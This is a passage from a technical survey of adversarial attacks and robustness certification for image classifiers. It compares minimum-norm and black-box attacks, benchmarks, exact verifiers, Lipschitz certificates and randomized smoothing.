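| Carlini–Wagner, one weight, up to 100 steps | 48 | 100% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| DeepFool | 41 | 98.5% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 99.6% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.18 |

DDN beat the full Carlini–Wagner search here with about 1/200 of the gradients, and took ten minutes with 100 steps. DeepFool had the lowest median distortion but failed on 15 images. The comparison may be slightly unfair to DDN because Rony and colleagues rounded its images to whole pixel values at every step, which matters at distortions this small, and they describe no rounding for the other two attacks.

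Later tests suggest that the rounding can make DDN considerably less effective. Cinà and colleagues ran two versions of DDN, one labelled NQ, apparently for "no quantisation". On one CIFAR-10 model, the NQ version scored 98.0% on their measure of attack quality and the ordinary version scored 82.4%.

FMN, short for fast minimum-norm, extends the idea to all four norms. It stores the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far, shrinks the radius towards that perturbation's length after a success and expands it after a failure. Like DDN, it uses one forward and one backward pass per step. However, it sometimes finds no adversarial perturbation. In tests by Cinà and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 model with a certified defence, FMN failed on about 9% of images under L1, even with no limit on the distance, while several other attacks succeeded on every image.

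### BP

BP, short for boundary projection, does its work in two stages. The first gets across the boundary as quickly as possible, and the second shortens the perturbation while keeping the image adversarial. Maho and colleagues, who chose BP as the white-box attack in RoBIC, describe the first stage as gradient descent with acceleration:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α γₜ₊₁ ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖.

Here L is a loss that falls as the image approaches the boundary. The numbers γ grow with each step, so the attack speeds up the longer it goes without success.

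The original version fixes α at 0.03. Maho and colleagues consider this too large for images close to the boundary and too small for distant ones. They set α separately for each image, using the same linear estimate as DeepFool:

α = L(x) / (‖∇L(x)‖ (γ₁ + … + γ_κ)).

If the loss were linear, the attack would land exactly on the boundary after κ steps. The attack uses a third of its total iterations for κ, so in a run of 30, the first stage has about ten steps to cross the boundary and the second stage has the rest.

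Maho and colleagues compared BP with Carlini–Wagner and PGD on an EfficientNet image classifier. PGD (projected gradient descent) is a fixed-budget attack that takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the perturbation back whenever it leaves the budget. With the best settings for each image and enough computation, all three attacks reached the same half-distortion, but BP needed the fewest gradients. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although attacks that follow the same gradients may also miss the same nearby parts of the boundary.

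### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench leaderboard, only checks whether any perturbation within a set budget causes an error. Two of its four attacks are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and continues from the best point found so far. The other two are FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack, a query-based attack that needs no gradients.

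The two versions of APGD differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, which in its untargeted form is

−(f_y − best rival logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

If the logits are 10, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, this gives −(10 − 7) / (10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 or adding a constant to them doesn't change the result. Scaling up a model's outputs therefore doesn't weaken the attack, whereas with cross-entropy it can make the gradient vanish.

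AutoAttack does not return a minimum distance because its APGD runs maximise the loss within the budget without minimising the perturbation. If one succeeds at an L∞ budget of 8/255, the minimum could still be 1/255. FAB does search for small perturbations, but it runs only on images on which the earlier attacks failed. Drawing a full curve of robust accuracy against budget therefore means running AutoAttack at many budgets.

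The computation needed for one run depends on the model. In tests by Scionis and colleagues at the standard L∞ budget, AutoAttack used 192 passes per image on a model that lost all its accuracy almost immediately, and 6,691 on one of the most robust models. On robust models, AutoAttack uses most of its passes on attacks that fail.

Targeted runs of APGD, which try several wrong classes in turn, are strong but slow. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) presents a faster alternative. The attack starts with cross-entropy, briefly pushes the image away from an unlikely class, and then switches to the logit ratio. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, it reduced accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds. Targeted APGD reduced it to 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds, while ordinary untargeted APGD with the logit ratio reduced it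 only to 68.23%. Reversing the order of the two losses weakened the new attack, leaving accuracy at 69.55%.

Scionis and colleagues also turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack in 2026, so that a single run replaces repeated runs at different budgets. Their version, APGDmin, estimates the starting radius from the linear formula, then shrinks or expands it using FMN's rule and changes the step size in proportion to the radius.

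### The attack frontier and the optimality index

Even a good attack misses some smaller perturbations that another attack finds. Rony and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, and the mean L2 norm of the perturbations was 2.08 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.84 for DDN. Taking the smallest perturbation that either of these attacks or DeepFool found for each image lowered the mean to 1.69.

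The attack frontier is a robustness curve built from the results of a pool of attacks. For each image, it uses the size of the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool has found, which is the pool's tightest estimate of the minimum perturbation.

The optimality index measures how close a single attack comes to it. Let ρ(0) be the model's clean accuracy and ε_min the distance at which accuracy on the frontier reaches zero. Write A for the area under the attack's own curve up to ε_min, and A* for the area under the frontier. In the form that Scionis and colleagues use,

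optimality = (ρ(0) ε_min − A) / (ρ(0) ε_min − A*).

The product ρ(0) ε_min is the area of the rectangle the plot would show if an attack never succeeded. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the frontier on every image scores 1. Cinà and colleagues, who introduced the measure, write the accuracy at the far end of the curve instead of ρ(0). That accuracy is zero by definition, but their explanation makes clear that they mean clean accuracy.

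Scores near 100% can hide sizeable differences in perturbation size. If the distances in the earlier five-image example (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0) are the frontier, the area A* is 0.4. An attack whose perturbations are all 10% longer has an area of 0.42 up to the cut-off at 1.0, so it scores 0.58 / 0.6, or about 97%. If the hardest image had a distance of 10 instead of 1, the rectangle would be ten times as wide, and the same attack, still 10% worse on every image, would score 99.7%. A few very resistant images can therefore push every attack's score towards 100%.

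### AttackBench

Carlini and Wagner reported that their attack on an Inception v3 network produced perturbations with a mean L2 norm of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. On the same architecture, Rony and colleagues later found the opposite order, with 0.47 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.38 for DeepFool. Papers that introduce attacks often report conflicting results like these because they use different code, settings and amounts of computation.

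AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, compares the attacks under the same conditions. It covers 102 implementations from six software libraries and the original authors' code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, including one undefended model for each dataset. The test images were the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The paper reports 815 experiments, although the runs it lists add up to 650.

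The benchmark gives each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and keeps its default settings, with a few exceptions such as Carlini–Wagner, whose usual search would far exceed that limit. A wrapper around the model counts the passes and, once they run out, returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can't make further progress. The wrapper also records the closest adversarial example found, because some implementations return the last one even when an earlier one was closer. For fixed-budget attacks, the benchmark adds a binary search over perturbation budgets, with ten runs sharing the 2,000 passes.

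The leading attacks, with their average optimality over the models, were:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% |
| L∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

Only L0 on CIFAR-10 has a clear winner. σ-zero, which replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation, leads FMN there by 13 percentage points. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, targeted and untargeted APGD are 0.1 points apart. APGD does surprisingly well for an attack designed for fixed budgets. This suggests that a good fixed-budget attack, combined with a search over budgets, can compete with attacks built to minimise the norm. The search can be slow, though. Under L1 on ImageNet, APGD took three times as long as PDPGD and led by less than one point.

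Nearly all the top attacks normalise or project the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step size, and none of them uses a fixed step size. DeepFool did badly under L2, scoring 67% on the undefended CIFAR-10 model and 27% on one of the robust models. Its original implementation used only about 4 forward and 24 backward passes on average, because the attack stops once it crosses the decision boundary and leaves the rest of the budget unused.

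An attack's implementation often mattered as much as the choice of attack. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, five implementations of the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack scored between 44.8% and 95.2%, although all five succeeded on more than 99% of images. On the undefended model, FMN scored 97.6% in its authors' version and 66.2% in the Foolbox library.

Cinà and colleagues traced some of the gaps between implementations to small differences in default settings. For L1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART's version defaults to five random starts instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L∞, the original APGD scored 39.1% and AdvLib's version scored 97%. The difference they noticed was in the default loss, which is the logit ratio in AdvLib and cross-entropy in the original. They also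 found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

The paper's scores for implementations with low success rates look unreliable. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, one version of APGD made a single forward pass and no backward pass. Its "success rate" of 5.2% is about the share of images that the model misclassifies anyway, so the attack did nothing and should score zero, but the paper gives it a score of 66.2%. This problem doesn't affect the leading implementations, which succeeded on nearly every image.

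### Combining attacks within a budget

No single attack in AttackBench matched the frontier, so Scionis and colleagues looked for the best combination from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks: PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, APGDmin, ALMA, DDN and σ-zero. Besides its ordinary run, each attack can target any of the nine most likely wrong classes, and most can also start from five random points. Each run can use up to 1,000 passes.

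A greedy procedure then divides a total budget of passes among these runs. It starts from nothing and repeatedly makes the addition that raises average optimality the most per extra pass. The procedure produced ensembles for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, each extending the one before. It chose the allocations using 17 robust models, and the ensembles were then tested on 13 held-out ones, with 1,000 images per model and norm. Average optimality on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the allocations carried over well to new models.

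The best single attack doesn't necessarily belong in the best ensemble. DDN ranked first in AttackBench under L2, but the procedure gave it no passes and gave most of the L2 budget to PDGD and ALMA. Presumably DDN found few short perturbations that the other attacks had missed. APGDmin received 9,000 of the 12,000 passes under L1 and 7,500 under L∞.

The next table compares the 12,000-pass ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The second column counts the models on which the ensemble's optimality was at least as high as AutoAttack's. The last column counts the models whose accuracy at the standard budget was no higher under the ensemble than under AutoAttack. The averages for AutoAttack come from the paper's scores for individual models.

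| Norm | Optimality at least equal | AutoAttack's average | Ensemble's average | At least as strong at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 5 of 13 |

The ensemble's advantage over AutoAttack is clearest for L2 perturbations. With only 4,000 passes, it matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 models. At the standard budget, the 12,000-pass version lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more on average than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet model, at an L2 norm of 3, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack had overestimated the model's robust accuracy by almost five points.

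Under L∞ at AutoAttack's usual budget, the most common test in the field, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger than the new ensemble, by 0.2 points on average. The ensemble's allocation was chosen for the whole curve, so a small loss at one budget is unsurprising.

Two features of the comparison favour the ensembles on optimality. First, the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, and that pool excludes AutoAttack. If AutoAttack found a shorter perturbation than any attack in the pool, the frontier would not reflect it. Second, Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's robustness curve by joining ten budgets with straight lines. Where a robustness curve is convex, as an exponential is, a straight line between two points lies above it and makes the attack look weaker. Neither problem affects the comparison at the standard budget, where the L2 advantage also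 appears.

The ensembles also take more computation than AutoAttack on weak models, because they use their full allocation on every image while AutoAttack stops at the first success. In return, they give the user a distance for each image.

The main limitation is that every attack in the pool is white-box and relies on gradients. Scionis and colleagues say their method can't faithfully evaluate models with misleading gradients or non-differentiable components. AutoAttack has some protection in such cases because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Scionis and colleagues suggest adding black-box attacks to their pool, which would require a common unit of computation, since query-based attacks use only forward passes.

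## How close attacks come to the true minimum

The smallest successful perturbation found by any attack is only an upper bound on the true minimum, and a lower bound requires a proof. If the best attack succeeds at an L2 norm of 0.5 and a proof rules out every perturbation shorter than 0.2, the minimum lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Stronger attacks and proofs can narrow this range, and if the bounds meet, they give the exact minimum.

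A program that can always decide whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance can find the minimum perturbation to any precision by binary search, but each of those decisions is hard to compute.

### Why an exact answer is hard

Most exact methods work on networks made of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether such a network has an adversarial example within a given distance of an image is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed adversarial example, but a method that quickly found one in every case would also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast general method.

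The proof relies on the fact that ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Since 1 − a stands for "not a", a network can combine such pieces to test whether its input satisfies a formula. Suppose it predicts one class when the input satisfies the formula and another class when it doesn't. Finding an adversarial example then amounts to solving the formula, which is the classic NP-complete problem. (A full proof also has to deal with pixel values between 0 and 1.)

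Proving that an image has no adversarial example is the complementary problem, and it is coNP-complete. One forward pass is enough to confirm an adversarial example, but nobody knows a general way to write an equally short proof that none exists.

These are worst-case results about networks that encode logic puzzles. Trained networks can be much easier, and exact solvers take advantage of that.

### How an exact solver encodes a network

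Each ReLU is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its input. Once a solver fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear, and finding the nearest adversarial example in L1 or L∞ becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. But 30 ReLUs have over a billion combinations of states, so the solver has to avoid trying most of them. Reluplex, an early solver, extends the simplex method for linear programmes and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary.

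Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, instead write the network as a mixed-integer programme, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with input z and output v, and suppose that z must lie between a negative bound l and a positive bound u. They add a variable a, which is 0 or 1, and four constraints:

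v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force v to be 0, and when a = 1, the second and fourth force v to equal z.

The solver first lets a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem back into a linear programme. If l = −1 and u = 3, an input of z = 0 could then produce an output as high as 0.75, although the true output is 0. Because the relaxed problem allows everything the network can do and more, its smallest perturbation is a lower bound on the true minimum. If that bound doesn't establish the true minimum, the solver tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately. It abandons a branch once the branch's lower bound exceeds the smallest perturbation already known. A good attack therefore speeds up the proof, and Marro and Lombardi started their solver from the best attack result for each image.

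Tight values of l and u save even more work. If z is positive for every permitted perturbation, or negative for every one, the ReLU has only one possible state and needs no extra variable. Tjeng and colleagues needed the extra variable for an average of only 312 of the 48,064 ReLUs in a digit classifier, with L∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver hit its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of images. However, that network classified only 27% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

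Training strongly affects how hard a network is to verify. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture. The solver needed 3.5 seconds per image for the network trained to satisfy a provable bound and 136 seconds for the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network had over four times as many ReLUs whose state (active or inactive) was undetermined.

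### Attacks compared with exact minima

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex and binary search to check the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their network, with three layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights, recognised 97% of handwritten digits. For each of ten digits, they tried to make the network output each of the nine wrong labels, giving 90 targeted problems.

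Under L∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 problems. On those, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the true minima averaged 0.038, on the 0 to 1 scale. The average gap was about 12%. On an adversarially trained version of the network, Reluplex finished 81, and the average gap was again about 12%.

Some errors were much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. Carlini and colleagues attributed these cases to gradient descent starting in the wrong direction and reaching a local minimum. When they first moved the image slightly towards the true solution, the attack found it, but random first steps made little difference. Random restarts may therefore not fix the worst cases.

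Exact minima also show whether a defence moves the decision boundary. On the 35 problems that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Gradient masking can't explain that increase, because Reluplex doesn't depend on the attack's gradients. Still, the minimum fell in 7 of the 35 cases, by 13% on average.

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison under L∞. They used about 2,250 images from each of two datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and 18 networks with 1,922 to 79,510 parameters. They computed upper bounds with seven attacks, one of them plain random noise, and exact minima with MIPVerify, the solver by Tjeng and colleagues. The table shows how far the average perturbation exceeded the true minimum.

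| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44% | 32% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |

DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but worse than PGD and Carlini–Wagner on digits, so pooling different attacks helps a lot. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary, alone found perturbations 18.5% larger than the minimum on digits. Yet removing it from the pool raised the pool's excess over the minimum from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack did. Attack settings that needed less computation gave results about as good and took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The whole study, including the exact solutions, took around 45,000 processor-core hours.

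The true gap may be somewhat larger than these averages. Marro and Lombardi left out the 12% of digit cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver failed to prove its answer optimal, and images that are hard for the solver may well be hard for the attacks too.

A small excess in distance can matter a lot at a fixed budget. Tjeng and colleagues took four digit classifiers with the same architecture, each trained for a different L∞ budget, and compared PGD with the exact answer for every test image. The last column of the table counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

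| Budget | Error before attack | Error under PGD | True error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 9.5% | 10.7% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.4% | 22.7% | 25.8% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.1% | 39.2% | 49.0% | 43% |

PGD mostly missed images whose true minimum was close to the budget, presumably because only a small part of the permitted region is adversarial for those images. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this by training a network whose minima lie just inside the budget, so that it falsely looks robust under PGD. AutoAttack would probably miss fewer such images because it combines several attacks and uses better step sizes.

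On small networks, a varied pool of gradient attacks gets within a few per cent of the minimum on average, but a single attack can be much further off. It is unclear how far these results carry over to larger models. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, over 300 times as many as the largest network that Marro and Lombardi solved. The comparisons also cover only L∞ and L1, whereas most distortions in minimum-norm benchmarks are L2.

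### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has tested verification tools on a common set of problems. A typical problem is to determine, within a time limit, whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance of one image. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Its developers describe the method in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The tool computes linear upper and lower bounds through the network, layer by layer. If these bounds show that the correct class always keeps the highest score, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem into cases, for example by fixing a ReLU as on or off, and computes tighter bounds for each case. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

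The problems have grown well beyond the digit classifiers of 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two datasets of small pictures, with about 100 seconds allowed per problem. One benchmark uses VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and allows 20 minutes for each of its 18 problems. Tools attempt problems of these sizes but may run out of time. A yes-or-no answer at one distance also takes much less computation than an exact minimum, which requires a series of such answers.

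Development has become faster too. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers run networks with finite precision, so rounding can affect whether a proof holds. An input very close to the boundary can change class depending on the software or the order of operations. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so, as Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could prove that no adversarial example existed while another produced one, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the limits exactly before it can overturn another tool's proof.

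### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A developer can also design a network so that a lower bound is easy to calculate. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance t never changes its output by more than Kt. Let g(x) be the lead of the correct class's logit over a rival's. To bring that lead down to zero, a perturbation must have a length of at least

g(x) / K.

With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of their bounds. For a linear classifier, the Lipschitz constant K is the length of the weight vector w, so the bound equals the exact distance to the boundary. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a network with a known Lipschitz constant can certify an image in one forward pass.

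Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid K for a deep network, but usually one that is far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give K = 1,024, even if the network cannot stretch any perturbation that much. Developers therefore use layers that preserve lengths, which keeps K at 1.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design up to two billion parameters on ImageNet. One model classified 57.0% of images correctly. Its certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 was 41.2%, meaning that it classified that share of images correctly with a proof that no perturbation up to that size would change the answer. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, this radius equals a distortion of only 0.09. Another model, trained for a radius of 1 (a distortion of 0.66), reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

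That second model's certified accuracy would therefore fall to half its clean accuracy at a distortion slightly above 0.66. In RoBIC, attacks needed a distortion of about 2.5 to halve the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the attack figure is only an upper bound, but it suggests that the best proofs for ImageNet models cover much smaller perturbations than attackers find on robust models.

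### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, whatever its size or architecture. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and asks the original classifier for a class. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that comes up most often over all possible noise. If the original classifier returns the winning class with probability p, where p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the L2 radius

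r = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula is easiest to derive when the original classifier has a flat boundary at distance r from the image. Only noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it has standard deviation σ, so the noisy image stays on the correct side with probability Φ(r/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for r gives the formula. The smoothed classifier changes its answer when p falls to one half, which happens exactly when the image has moved a distance r and reached the boundary.

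A flat boundary is the worst case. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the probability that the noisy image lands near a given point changes by a factor that depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The winning class loses the most probability when it occupies the points where this factor is smallest, which are the points on one side of a flat surface perpendicular to δ. The radius therefore holds for every classifier with the same p.

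With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16 on the 0 to 1 scale. For a 224 by 224 image, that is a distortion of about 0.76. The certificate is much weaker for L∞. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the best L∞ results from smoothing come from converting the L2 radius. An L2 radius of 1.16 guarantees safety only for changes of up to 0.76/255 per value, which is less than one pixel step.

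The guarantee is also statistical. Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates a lower limit on it, at some confidence level, from many noise samples. If the network assigns every sample to the same class, then at 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, 100 samples support a radius of 0.75, 1,000 support 1.23, and 100,000 support 1.91. The radius grows slowly with the number of samples, and at this confidence level 100,000 samples can't certify more than about 3.8σ, even when they all agree. *RRISE* (2026) puts the graphics-processor time needed to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with that many samples at over 1,500 hours.

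Using fewer samples saves time but certifies fewer images. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates that the average loss in certified accuracy is at most about z/√n, where n is the number of samples and z is 3.1 at 99.9% confidence. This limit is about ten percentage points with 1,000 samples and one point with 100,000.

A randomized smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. The original classifier may still misclassify the same image after a distortion of 0.1, because a tiny region of errors nearby hardly affects the smoothed classifier's vote over noisy copies of the image. The certificate is therefore not a lower bound on the original classifier's minimum adversarial perturbation.

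### How far smoothing certificates fall short of attacks

*Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested a smoothed ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images against three decision-based attacks, allowing each up to 2,000 queries. The attacks needed perturbations at least 30 times as long as the certified radius.

The true minimum lies within that wide range. The attacks used only predicted classes, so a white-box attack might well have found shorter perturbations. The certificate is calculated for the worst possible boundary and can't exceed a fixed multiple of the noise. With σ = 0.05, one of the settings they used, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify an L2 norm of only 0.19, however far away the boundary was. Smoothing can evidently move the boundary much further than its certificate shows. For one image, Maho and colleagues followed the direction of a white-box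 attack on the original model and found that the smoothed model's boundary lay about 4 units of L2 norm beyond the original's.

Larger certificates need more noise, which lowers accuracy. The ResNet-50 lost about 3% of its accuracy at σ = 0.05 and 12% at σ = 0.15. Retraining on noisy images made it possible to use σ = 0.25 with a similar loss of accuracy and gave larger certificates, but the retrained model was no harder to attack than the ordinary one at σ = 0.15.

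When the smoothed classifier used more samples, its certified radius was larger and all three attacks succeeded with smaller perturbations. With few samples, its predictions near the boundary vary from one query to the next, which disrupts the binary search the attacks use to locate the boundary.

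## How query-based attacks shrink a perturbation

The attacks on smoothed classifiers used only predicted classes. Such decision-based attacks operate mostly at the decision boundary, because the predicted class changes only there. Score-based attacks can start from the original image, since almost any change to it shifts the scores slightly.

### Attacks that see scores

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, is an early attack that estimates slopes one pixel value at a time. It uses finite differences, which means it changes a value slightly, measures how much the loss changes, and divides that change by the size of the step. It then passes the resulting gradient to the Carlini–Wagner attack, as Dong and colleagues explain.

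NES (natural evolution strategies) instead moves all the pixel values at once in random directions. Let L be the loss that the attacker wants to lower, uⱼ a random direction and β a small step. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, give an estimate equivalent to

ĝ = (1/J) Σⱼ uⱼ [L(x + βuⱼ) − L(x − βuⱼ)] / β,

where J is the number of queries and the sum runs over J/2 directions. Directions along which the loss changes steeply get a large weight, and flat ones get almost none. A later method, AutoZOOM, compares every L(x + βuⱼ) with the same L(x), so each direction takes one query instead of two.

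A few hundred directions give only a poor estimate of the gradient. If the attacker measures exact slopes along q random orthogonal directions, the cosine between the best estimate and the true gradient is about √(q/N), where N is the number of pixel values. For an ImageNet photograph and 200 directions, the cosine is 0.036. Against a linear classifier, a perturbation along this estimate would have to be 27 times the minimum length. Getting within 60 degrees of the gradient would take about 37,600 directions. Attacks therefore either take small steps and estimate the gradient again after each one, so that the random errors partly cancel, or search a space with fewer dimensions.

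Square Attack, the query-based part of AutoAttack, uses random search without estimating gradients. It starts from a striped perturbation that uses the whole budget, then repeatedly changes a randomly placed square patch and keeps the change if the loss moves in the direction the attacker wants. The squares shrink as the attack goes on.

Square Attack looks for an error within a fixed budget, a task that suits its gradient-free search. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that gradient estimation tends to be better at minimising a perturbation, while gradient-free search tends to be better at finding an error within a fixed budget, especially in L∞.

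Square Attack depends heavily on a good starting pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) compares it with a new attack, RIBA, at an L∞ budget of 0.05. On a convolutional network, Square Attack fooled the model on many images with very few queries, but RIBA needed significantly fewer queries on the hardest 5% of images. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, RIBA also had a much lower median query count. This suggests that Square Attack's starting pattern suits convolutional networks better.

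### HopSkipJump

The predicted class stays the same over large regions, so a finite difference is zero unless its two points lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Decision-based attacks therefore start with an image that the model already misclassifies, usually one very different from the original, and bring it closer.

HopSkipJump, published in 2020, works as follows:

1. Take any misclassified image, such as random noise or a photograph of another class. Binary-search along the line between it and the original to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
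2. Add many small random perturbations to this point, one at a time, and ask the model to classify each result.
3. Average the random perturbations, counting each as positive if the model still errs and negative if it does not. The average approximates the boundary's normal, the direction at a right angle to the boundary.
4. Step along the normal into the misclassified region, binary-search back towards the original image, and return to step 2.

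In symbols, the estimate in step 3 is

n ≈ (1/q) Σₖ φ(x_b + σuₖ) uₖ,

where x_b is the boundary point, σ is the size of the probes, and φ is +1 for an error and −1 otherwise. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use the same average inside a compressed representation of the image.

Step 4 first moves away from the original image, but the search back then removes more distance than the step added. Suppose the boundary is flat and the original lies at a distance of 1 from it. The current boundary point is 3 units to the side of the nearest one, so the perturbation has length √(1 + 9), or 3.16. A step of length 1 along the true normal doubles the point's height above the original from 1 to 2. The line back to the original then crosses the boundary only 1.5 units to the side of the nearest point, so the perturbation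 shrinks to √(1 + 2.25), or 1.80.

In practice the estimated normal is far from the true one. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate the expected accuracy of a closely related estimate that also uses only signs. When the number of probes q is much smaller than the number of pixel values N, their formula gives a cosine of about √(2q/πN), which is 80% of what exact slopes would give. With 200 probes, the cosine is 0.20 on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.03 on an ImageNet photograph, so the number of pixel values affects accuracy much more than the loss of scores does. The decision-based attacker also needs queries for the binary searches that keep returning to the boundary.

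*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a newer attack in this family, mixes the current direction with the estimated normal. It uses binary search to find the weight on the normal at which the mixed direction reaches the boundary at the same distance as the current one. Smaller weights can give a shorter perturbation, and two-thirds of that weight came close to the best in the paper's experiments. This rule is empirical and has no proof. TtBA also checks whether the search is stuck and, if so, tries to move it elsewhere.

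### Using the shape of the boundary

GeoDA gets more use from each estimated normal by assuming that the boundary near the image is almost flat. The shortest perturbation to a flat boundary lies along the normal, so the attack searches from the original image in that direction. If the boundary curves sharply, the normal at one point may poorly approximate the direction to the nearest boundary point.

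CGBA allows for a curved boundary by searching along a semicircle. The semicircle's diameter is the line from the original image to the current boundary point, and its plane contains that line and the estimated normal. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current boundary point is. If the boundary is flat and the normal is exact, the nearest boundary point also lies on the semicircle. Khine and colleagues note that the semicircle is certain to cross the boundary, however the boundary curves.

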